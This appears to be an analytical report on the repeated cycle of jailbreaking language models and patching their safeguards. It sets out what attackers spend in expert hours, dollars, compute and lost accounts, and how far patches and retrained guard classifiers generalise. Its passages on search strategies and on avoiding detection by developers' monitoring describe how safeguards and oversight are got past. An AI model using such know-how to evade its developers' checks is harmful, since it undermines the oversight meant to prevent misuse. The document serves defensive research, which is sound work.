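# Attacker and defender costs in repeated jailbreak-patch cycles

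## The jailbreak-and-patch cycle, and why counting mistakes does not settle it

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and many add a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. People find ways past these safeguards, developers repair them, and people search again. A patch is any change a developer makes to the safeguards to block a known jailbreak.

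Attackers are likely to keep finding jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about repairing one such failure, Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If they do keep coming, a developer needs a way to judge a long series of failures and repairs as a whole. One way, from game theory, is to treat the contest as a repeated game in which the two sides move in turn, and each spends resources on its moves and can stop when they are no longer worth it.

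### One turn of the cycle

A round starts with a search, in which somebody tries inputs against the live system until one works. The search cost is the money and time they spend, plus any accounts they lose when the developer closes them. Criminals, hobbyists, academics and testers invited by the developer all search, so the person who finds a jailbreak may report it and never use it. If an attacker does use it, the exposure window runs from the first successful use to the patch that stops it.

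Next the developer has to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a reviewing system can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, because answers stream out in real time and careful review, especially by humans, is slow or expensive. Under that assumption, every new jailbreak an attacker uses yields at least one harmful answer before anyone can react. Outside researchers can report a jailbreak before anyone uses it maliciously.

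The developer then patches the system and redeploys it. The patch may involve retraining the guard classifier on the new examples, training the model further, or restricting the tools it can use. Peng and colleagues use the term "rapid response" for a policy of watching for new jailbreaks and updating the safeguards soon after seeing a few examples, instead of relying on one fixed defence. They also built a benchmark to measure how far such updates generalise. Once the old jailbreak stops working, the attacker modifies it to get round the patch, searches for a new one, or stops attacking the system.

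One round from June 2026 is unusually well documented. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls to the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic also announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, through which researchers can submit further jailbreaks, in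 effect inviting them to begin the next round's search.

Any step in the cycle can fail. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold: testing must keep reaching the attacks that still work, repairs must stop what testers report, and later updates must preserve earlier repairs. The third can fail because further training can disrupt a model's existing safety training. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set the timetable for updates alone, and give no guarantee of acting on a finding. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release, so he has a stake in the issue but also better access than most.

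### The classifier as a learner

The guard classifier's part in the cycle, taken alone, is an old problem in learning theory. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, described a learner with no separate training period. In each of a sequence of trials, it receives a case, answers 0 or 1, and then receives feedback on whether the answer was correct, which it can use to improve its next answer. For a guard classifier, the case is a request, 0 means "allow" and 1 means "block". Monitoring, user complaints and outside reports supply the feedback. A mistake is either a jailbreak that gets through or a false refusal, meaning a harmless request that the safeguards block.

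Littlestone measured such a learner by its worst case, using a mistake bound. This is a proved upper limit on how many errors a learning rule makes on any sequence of cases, even if an adversary picks both the cases and their order. Jailbreakers do pick both, so a mistake bound is attractive against them, while a guarantee that holds only for typical users would be worth little.

The halving algorithm is the simplest way to bound the number of mistakes. Suppose the developer has 1,024 candidate rules for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and one of them is perfect, though nobody knows which. The classifier labels each request by a majority vote of the remaining rules, then removes every rule that the correction shows was wrong. Each mistake means that at least half the rules were wrong, so at most 512 remain after one mistake, 256 after two, and one after ten. That last rule must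 be the perfect one, which is never removed. The classifier therefore makes at most ten mistakes in total, against any attacker. For a class C of |C| rules, the bound is log₂|C|.

Sometimes the true limit is lower. In an example adapted from Littlestone, there are 1,024 possible requests and 1,024 rules, each of which blocks exactly one request and allows the rest. The majority vote is always "allow", so the classifier errs only when the single harmful request turns up, and that error identifies the right rule. The worst case is therefore one mistake rather than ten.

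In other classes an adversary can force all ten mistakes. This happens, for example, when 1,024 requests are ranked by how dangerous they look and each rule is a cutoff in that ranking. The adversary asks about the middle of the range still in doubt, declares the classifier's answer wrong, and repeats. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, restate a result of Maass and Turán that for such cutoffs, or thresholds, on n points, the best possible learner makes exactly log₂ n mistakes, rounded down, in the worst case.

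Now suppose every request has a score between 0 and 1, the cutoff can be any real number in that range, and requests at or above the cutoff are harmful. The adversary begins with a request that scores 1/2. If the classifier blocks it, the adversary declares it harmless, so the cutoff must lie above 1/2, and asks about 3/4. If the classifier allows that one, the adversary declares it harmful, so the cutoff lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and asks about 5/8. Each mistake halves the range in doubt, so after k mistakes its width is 1/2ᵏ, which is never zero. A range between two different numbers always has a midpoint, as *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) points out in its version of the construction, so the adversary can always force another mistake. No finite mistake bound exists, even though a single number describes each rule completely.

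Thresholds have no mistake bound here because the adversary chooses the cases. When cases are drawn at random, thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn, because few cases fall inside the shrinking range where the threshold could still lie. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to show that researchers usually read the theory of mistake bounds as a negative result because even very simple classes have no bound.

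"No finite bound" is also a weaker claim than "endless mistakes". *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes a class for which a learner makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence, yet no single number bounds the mistakes across all sequences. Cutoffs on the whole numbers behave this way. Suppose each request has a whole-number score, requests at or above an unknown cutoff are harmful, and the classifier blocks only requests that score at least as high as one it already knows to be harmful. Each mistake then reveals a harmful request with a lower score than any before it, and the scores cannot keep falling forever because they are whole numbers. But the adversary can start with as high a score as it likes, so nobody can give a limit on the number of mistakes in advance.

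Which case applies to a real language model? Strictly speaking, text of limited length over a fixed vocabulary gives a finite number of inputs, and any finite set of inputs has a finite bound. The number is useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs only ten pieces long, and if harmful and harmless inputs could be mixed in any pattern, an adversary could force a mistake on every one of them. Bounds become small only when somebody can restrict the possible rules to a short list and be sure that a perfect rule is on it. No developer is in that position. (When no rule on the list is perfect, theorists measure regret instead, which compares the learner with the best single fixed strategy.)

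Majumdar and Chavan ask when repeated testing and repair will have dealt with every attack, and they find a similar split between two cases without using a learning rule. If the set of possible attacks is finite, each unresolved attack has at least some fixed chance of discovery per round, and repairs work and last, then the defence is complete after finitely many rounds with probability 1. By their formula, if there are 1,024 attacks and each has a 1% chance of discovery per round, 1,154 rounds are enough to finish with 99% probability. If the set keeps growing, for instance because the model accepts longer and longer conversations, each particular attack is still repaired eventually, but at any given moment some attack may remain open, and a patient attacker needs only one.

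### What a count leaves out

Even if a developer had a guarantee of at most ten mistakes, it would not know when they would happen. Littlestone observed that an adversary could repeat one easy case as often as it liked before presenting anything difficult, so a year without mistakes doesn't show that they are over. The developer also would not know how severe the mistakes would be. If the worst single mistake causes harm L, ten mistakes can cause up to 10L, which is an unacceptable amount when L is the harm from a mass-casualty attack. The count is ten whether every mistake is a leaked swear word or one of them is a working recipe for a weapon.

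Peng and colleagues accept this limit on their own proposal. They list low-stakes failures among the conditions under which rapid response can work, and warn that relying on it alone may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. In their account, it matters whether a misuser needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model, which gives the developer time to step in, or only a few. They also ask whether people tend to try a new jailbreak on trivial requests before dangerous ones. If they do, the failures on trivial requests serve as a warning. Majumdar and Chavan similarly note that a report on a real failure can help prevent the next one, but the initial harm has already happened.

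Counting mistakes also gives a missed attack and a false refusal the same weight, but developers don't weigh them equally. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. It calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier with such a margin may well make more mistakes than one without it, but Anthropic accepted many minor errors to avoid a few serious ones.

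The industry has begun to rate how serious different jailbreaks are, at least roughly. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones that unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published a draft rating system. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, a jailbreak gets zero to three points on each of four scales: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. Added capability matters most, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new ranks low however well it works. The forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

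The Fable 5 bypass shows how poorly a count of mistakes can measure what each side gains or loses. By Anthropic's account, this one mistake gave an attacker almost nothing, since every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its account deserves some skepticism. Yet the episode shut out every Fable 5 user for nearly three weeks and left a classifier that refuses legitimate work more often.

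The attacker's costs and returns also explain why an unlimited supply of mistakes need not be a disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and brings in $1,000 for each day it works. If the developer patches it after two days, the attacker loses $3,000 and will lose the same amount next time, however many undiscovered jailbreaks remain. An attacker who expects this has no financial reason to start. If the patch takes ten days, the attacker makes a profit of $5,000 and has reason to try again. The classifier's mistake bound is the same in both cases, and only the speed of repair differs. Even a fast patch doesn't reduce the attacker's return if the first answer provides all the value, because the patch comes after that answer.

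Whether a developer is safe from a given attacker depends on each side's costs and gains in each round. A developer may be safe from some attackers without any mistake bound, yet not safe enough from others even with a very good one.

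## What it costs an attacker to find a working jailbreak

The $5,000 search cost in that example combines working time, computing and lost accounts. For a commercial model, the computing cost is mostly per-query fees. The jailbroken answers may also be worse than the model's normal ones, so the attacker gets less for the same money. Researchers have measured hours, query fees, computation and answer quality, usually one at a time. None of the studies below estimates the cost of lost accounts.

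Most of these studies look for universal jailbreaks, which here means ones that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. The measured costs therefore fit an attacker who needs the model's help throughout a long project. They probably overstate the costs for someone with a single question, who can stop at the first useful answer.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the safeguards of leading models, records how long its specialists take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the resulting jailbreak worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. Breaking the later model took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack, which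 worked on 89% of such requests.

The institute found gaps nearly as large between models of the same period. For the same category of request, finding a jailbreak took 30 minutes on one recent model and five hours on another developer's. One model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. A model with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, took 20 minutes. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much developers invest in defences. In data from a public attack competition, models' general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness.

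In 2026 the institute's team found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. The previous year's figure was about seven hours, but that was for biology, which developers defend most heavily.

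The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the top salary for institute staff below the senior leaders as about $195,000. At an assumed 1,800 working hours a year, that is $108 an hour, so the six hours one person spent on the GPT-5.5 jailbreak cost about $650. An attacker might have to pay more, since many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. At $2 million a year, six hours would cost about $6,700.

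Neither sum includes the years of practice behind those six hours. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". He also says that whenever defenders improved during the team's two years of work, the team built more sophisticated attacks. Attack time therefore measures the work left for people who already have good tools and know where to look. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

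### What a crowd spends

Anthropic's public tests give a rough idea of how much effort a larger and more mixed group puts into finding a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first test in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours across two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's guard classifiers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The prototype also blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic improved it and opened the new version to the public in February 2025.

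Four participants broke the defences at all eight levels of the public challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) reports an estimated 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 messages for the whole challenge. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

The challenge took 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak, hundreds of times the institute's seven hours, but its total includes the time of everybody who failed, while the institute counts only the time of an expert who succeeded. The seven-hour figure is the better guide to how long a skilled attacker needs, and the 3,700-hour figure to how much effort a loose community might spend before somebody succeeds. The $55,000 is a poor guide to either. It works out at about $15 per hour, and most of those hours earned nothing, so participants presumably also came for the challenge or the publicity.

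Anthropic has since tested a later generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours of attacks without a full universal jailbreak, meaning that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak against that system is therefore unknown, since the 1,700 hours only measure how long people searched without finding one.

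### A price list in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, put a dollar cost on finding a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. One of the models was Claude Fable 5, tested about two weeks after it returned to service with its new classifier.

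The team started with 67 known techniques, which combine in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. To save money, the team first tried each candidate on only eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half of those went on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half again went on to the full set of 72. The team counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

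| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | From 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above roughly $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above roughly $14,000 |

Expertise greatly raised the success rate against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2% to 46%. The expert mostly did better in the same places where random search already did well, so skill sped up the search more than it uncovered new kinds of weakness. Against the two stronger models, neither random search nor the expert found any universal jailbreaks.

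The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its total spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 were probably variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend testing candidates one at a time until one worked. They considered a thrifty attacker, who tries each candidate on eight requests and pays for a full test of about 100 only if it looks promising, and a less careful one, who gives every candidate the full test.

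The cost of finding a working jailbreak depends heavily on which attacker one assumes. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the average cost for cyber requests to Grok 4.5 is $24. The thrifty attacker pays $206 and the careless one $954. All three methods rank the models in the same order, so the leaderboard is a better guide to which model is harder to break than to what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this for universal jailbreaks, since neither search found one in biology.

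Grading errors probably make the prices somewhat too high, because the table may undercount universal jailbreaks. The team used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and checked 600 of its verdicts by hand. That model missed about 24% of real successes and counted about 2% of failures as successes.

### What "above $14,000" means

A search that finds nothing can still put a lower limit on the cost. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 candidate jailbreaks drawn at random from a pool, at $15 each, and all of them fail. If 0.3% of the pool worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If more of the pool worked, the chance would be smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the pool works. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 tries on average, which would cost about $5,000.

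More generally, if n tries all fail at a price of c each, then by the rule of three, at 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of the candidates work, and the expected cost of finding one that does is above about nc/3. Statisticians call this cost figure censored because the true value lies beyond the point where measurement stopped. The true cost may be infinite, if no candidate in the pool works.

Timm and colleagues apply the rule with some adjustments for screening and arrive at a limit of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 in biology. The shared figure does not show that these safeguards are equally strong, because the limit depends on how many candidates the testers tried and what each try cost. If the testers had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, they would have reported a limit ten times as high for the same models.

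The limit also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker can spend less. In the example with 1,000 failures, suppose the share of working candidates is 0.3%. About 63% of attackers would then find a jailbreak before spending $5,000. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong, because an individual attacker could succeed for less. When many attackers search separately, at least one of them is more likely to succeed early, even if each has a small budget.

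The pool of attacks is also limited because it excludes those that adapt to a particular model's responses, which cost FAR.AI too much to run thousands of times. FAR.AI says such attacks can work especially well against the most robust models, so the pool lacks the attacks most likely to succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 shows how much this can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested that model at the end of June 2026, but the AI Security Institute had broken it in six hours that spring. OpenAI had changed its safeguards in the meantime, so the results don't contradict each other, but an attacker who can invent new techniques isn't bound by the price of searching through old ones.

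If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,700 hours without one would imply, by the rule of three, an average of more than about 570 hours per jailbreak. But people improve with practice and share what they learn, so their hours aren't independent tries, and the real limit is less certain than this calculation implies.

### Tools, and sharing what they find

FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit. Part of it would be easy to replace. According to the announcement, the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Adapting dozens of techniques, writing software to combine them and building a reliable way to grade the answers would take much longer.

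An attacker pays for tools once and for each new jailbreak separately. If the tools cost F and each jailbreak costs c to find, the average cost of k jailbreaks is F/k + c. With invented figures of $100,000 for tools and $300 to find each jailbreak, an attacker who finds one jailbreak pays $100,300 for it, one who finds ten pays $10,300 each, and one who finds a thousand pays $400 each. Expensive tools may therefore deter someone who wants a single jailbreak but make little difference to a group that attacks models for years.

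A patch usually takes away the attacker's jailbreak but leaves the tools, so an attacker who returns after a patch incurs c again but not F. Later rounds may therefore cost the attacker less than the first, unless the patch also stops the other jailbreaks that the same tools can find.

Sharing lowers the cost per person further. If the group with ten jailbreaks passes one of them to 100 people, each person's share of the $10,300 is $103, and someone who copies it from a forum pays nothing. But wide circulation also makes a jailbreak easier for the developer to find, which probably reduces how long it works. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch them, so they wrote new versions using only the underlying ideas.

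Sharing a jailbreak also does little to spread the risk of being caught. Each user still has to send harmful requests from an account, and that account can be closed no matter how little the user paid for the jailbreak.

### Worse answers from a jailbroken model

A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards may still produce poor answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how poor these answers are. Instructions for a weapon are difficult to grade, so they made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

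The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that a jailbreak removes, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. Among eight jailbreaks, some barely reduced accuracy, while one cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%. Jailbreaks that got past refusals at similar rates could have very different taxes, so the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful answer, is a poor guide to how useful the answers are.

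For a time, this gave developers some hope that stronger safeguards would force attackers to use complicated jailbreaks, which would make the model's answers worse. Results from newer models have weakened that hope. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using multiple-choice science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. The stronger models could understand heavily disguised questions that the weaker ones could not.

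The strongest jailbreak in the study had almost no jailbreak tax. It got 92% to 100% of harmful test questions past Anthropic's classifier, and Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe, and this advice is more credible because it comes from a company with something to lose by it.

Their method favours the attacker somewhat. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the questions and kept the best result, which a real attacker who can't check the answers may be unable to do. Multiple-choice questions are also short. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a selection of jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average. If each step is 7.7% less likely to succeed and ten steps must all succeed, the chance of finishing falls by more than half. An attacker with a long project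 may therefore still lose substantial performance, even with a model that answers single questions almost perfectly.

### Cheap computation and the risk of being noticed

Cipher designers have long rated ciphers by work factor, the computation needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. They object that researchers usually report how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of queries, as if every query took the same amount of computation. Some attacks need only a few words from the target model, while others run a second model to rewrite each attempt or do thousands of calculations before sending it.

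A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation an attacker has used per request. That computation includes running the attacker's own models and the model that judges the answers. A developer can use the curve to see how much computation it takes to reach a 50% success rate, and to compare very different attacks on the same scale.

The curves show differences between models that an ordinary success rate misses. Against two small versions of the Qwen2.5 model, the attack that used the least compute succeeded 99% and 98% of the time within ten queries. Reaching a 50% success rate took about 8 trillion arithmetic operations on the smaller version and 13 trillion on the larger. Within a single model, the compute required also varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

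The cost depends even more on which attack is measured. Moving from the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to one 14 times its size multiplied the cost of the most expensive attack by 20, but that of the cheapest by only 2.8. An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest, so the smaller increase is what protects the model. Extra safety training on another small model, Qwen3-4B, raised the cost of two attacks, but it also allowed a third to reach a 50% success rate, which it had never done on the original model.

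All of these attacks cost very little money. The most expensive took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, that is at most five cents per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and attacking a large commercial model costs more. But even at 100 times the price, an attack would cost only $5 per request. The researchers argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. That seems right, but computing costs alone are unlikely to be high enough.

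In 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute described an automated search that beat a strong classifier with about 660,000 queries, at a total cost of about $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query. Almost any attacker could afford that, but 660,000 queries are difficult to hide. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge averaged about 80 messages per hour of effort, and at that pace one person would need more than 8,000 hours to send that many.

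Even FAR.AI's much cheaper searches leave a record of many harmful requests. About one in 16 random candidates was a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5, and the team screened each candidate on 40 harmful requests across the five domains. Finding one therefore took roughly 640 requests on average, before any further testing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it took about 2,200. All of these requests asked for help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's prices cover the query fees but not any accounts an attacker might lose by sending the requests.

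Replacing closed accounts could cost an attacker more than the queries used to find a jailbreak. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker needs 660,000 queries, which cost $330 in total, and that the developer closes an account after every 1,000 queries. If each replacement costs $20, the attacker spends $13,200 on 660 accounts, 40 times the cost of the queries. Even if each account lasted for 40,000 queries, replacing accounts would cost as much as the queries. An attacker with a supply of stolen accounts would pay less. A developer that checks identities before granting access could make each lost account far more expensive to replace.

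An attacker who is noticed can lose more than an account. If the developer detects the search early enough, it can start on a patch before the attacker finds a jailbreak, and the money spent searching may be wasted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a similar race, in which an attacker tries one model after another, hoping to find a weak one before attracting enough attention to get caught.

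For automated attacks on well-defended models, then, the attacker's main burden is probably the risk of detection, which a developer can raise by watching for suspicious queries and closing accounts quickly. An attacker can reduce this risk by sending fewer, better-chosen queries, but that takes skill, and at the rates above, a few hours of skilled work cost more than the whole automated search.

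## How many related jailbreaks one patch blocks

A patch raises an attacker's costs only if it blocks more than the exact jailbreak the developer saw. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can draw from 10,000 candidate jailbreaks at $1 per try, and that 100 of them work. Finding one costs $100 on average. The 100 fall into ten families of ten, and each family expresses one idea in different words. If the developer blocks only the wording it saw, the attacker can change a few words and have a working jailbreak for another dollar or two. If the developer blocks the whole family, rewording no longer helps, and the attacker has to search the pool again. Since 90 candidates still work, finding one now costs $111 on average.

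That is only about a tenth more than before, because nine families remain. One wide patch mainly removes the cheap next step, so the attacker has to pay the full search cost again. Searching becomes much more expensive only after the developer has blocked many families. With nine blocked, ten working candidates remain and the average search costs $1,000. A developer who blocked one wording at a time would need 90 patches to reach the same point.

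FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each. A patch that blocked only one of them would raise the average cost of finding one that still works to $59, while a patch that blocked 42 would triple it to $174.

### Clearing families instead of single jailbreaks

The number of related jailbreaks each patch blocks also determines how long the developer needs to block existing jailbreaks. Majumdar and Chavan use the term "patch region" for a set of attacks that a single patch can block, and calculate how much time such regions save.

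Suppose there are 100 working jailbreaks, and a tester comes across one of them at random in each round, including ones the developer has already patched. When k jailbreaks remain unpatched, the chance of finding one of them is k/100, so the average wait is 100/k rounds. Adding up the waits from k = 100 down to k = 1 gives 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 519 rounds. The last ten jailbreaks take about 293 of those rounds, more than half the total, compared with about 69 for the first 50.

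If the same 100 jailbreaks form ten equal families and each patch blocks a whole family, the average wait for an unpatched jailbreak is 10/k rounds when k families are left. The total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. The developer makes a tenth as many patches but finishes almost 18 times as fast, because it no longer has to wait for every individual jailbreak to appear.

The calculation assumes that every patch works and that the families are the same size. If each patch has only a 50% chance of clearing its family, and a failed patch doesn't undo earlier ones, the total doubles to about 59 rounds. Unequal families can increase the total more. Suppose there are nine families of 11 jailbreaks and one jailbreak that resembles nothing else. The developer still needs only ten patches, but the unrelated jailbreak turns up once in 100 rounds on average, so finishing takes more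 than 100 rounds on average. Majumdar and Chavan point out that even a large region may take a long time to repair if testers rarely encounter it.

Real attackers and testers don't sample at random, and nobody knows how many jailbreak families there are. But the arithmetic shows that the quantity to measure is how much of a family the developer can block after seeing one or a few of its members.

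### Training a guard on jailbreaks nobody has tried yet

Peng and colleagues widen a patch by having a language model write variations on a single jailbreak that the developer has seen. The model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes new ones in the same style that ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues had it make 1,000 attempts for each strategy, then trained the guard classifier on the results and an equal number of harmless requests.

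The guard scores each input, and the last step is to choose the threshold above which the system blocks it. Peng and colleagues set the threshold so that the updated system refused requests at the same rate as the old one. Otherwise, a guard that only blocked more of everything could appear to have learned about jailbreaks.

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, tests this procedure against six published attack strategies on three target models: GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Each strategy has one form that is shown to the guard and an altered form that is withheld from it, to imitate an attacker who modifies an old jailbreak after a patch. The researchers used 100 harmful requests to produce the examples, another 100 to test attacks in the same form, and 100 more to test the altered ones.

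They compared five ways to update the defence using the generated variants: retraining the guard, writing text-matching rules, training a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, showing the guard the most similar past jailbreaks whenever a new input arrives, and adding a protective instruction to each user's prompt.

Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks in the same form and more than 15 for altered ones. Text-matching rules cut the success rate of attacks in the same form by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but they lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed. This is expected, since a rule written to match certain strings is unlikely to catch attacks that use others.

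The variants made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues retrained the guard on the observed examples alone, attacks of both forms still succeeded about 12% of the time on average. With the full 1,000 attempts per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. The capability of the model writing the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest to the strongest model they tried cut the success rate by about 40%, and not every step up in capability helped. The guard improved even though many variants failed to make the intended request. One that should have asked for instructions for a bomb asked how to build a device for warning a community in an emergency.

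If every attempt has the same chance of success, a 15-fold cut in that chance means the attacker needs 15 times as many attempts. An altered attack that used to take two attempts now takes about 30. At five cents per attempt, the cost rises from 10 cents to $1.50, which is too little to deter anyone. The 28 extra attempts may matter more, because each gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

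The average success rate can also fall sharply while one attack still works. Suppose each of the six altered attacks succeeded half the time before the update. Afterwards, five never succeed and the sixth succeeds one time in five. The average has fallen 15-fold, from 50% to 3.3%, but an attacker who finds out which attack still works needs only about five attempts per success.

These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. The benchmark measures how well an update covers new forms of a strategy the guard has already seen, so it gives no reason to expect protection against an entirely new strategy. The effect on false refusals is also uncertain. Refusals rose only slightly after retraining, but the researchers measured them on ordinary chatbot queries from which others had already removed inappropriate content, and such queries are rarely borderline. A patch could allow them and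 still block legitimate questions from a biology student or a security engineer, much as the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the original guard had never been trained on ordinary chatbot queries like these, in which case the rise was small partly because retraining included them.

### A guard that updates itself in production

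Developers now use the approach in production. Anthropic's safeguards include it, according to *Rapid Poison*, a paper about the security of the update process. The most detailed record of a series of such patches comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guard classifier to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how Sangfor has repaired that classifier since April 2026.

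A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that a new kind of jailbreak is getting past the guard and collect at least 30 examples of it. A language model identifies from these how the jailbreak changes the form of a request, then applies the same changes to a set of requests covering ten categories of harm. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.

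The harmless half keeps the patch from blocking too much. It contains harmless requests rewritten in the jailbreak's form, so the guard cannot do well by blocking everything in that form. Some of these requests are deliberately close to being harmful. When the new threat is a topic rather than a jailbreak, such as help with gambling, every harmless example is about that topic, so the guard has to distinguish a request for betting advice from a request for help with quitting.

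The system then runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every example where the guard's answers are wrong or uncertain, and only some of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard from the base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far. The new guard goes into service if it scores well on the new threat and does not do much worse than before on the old ones.

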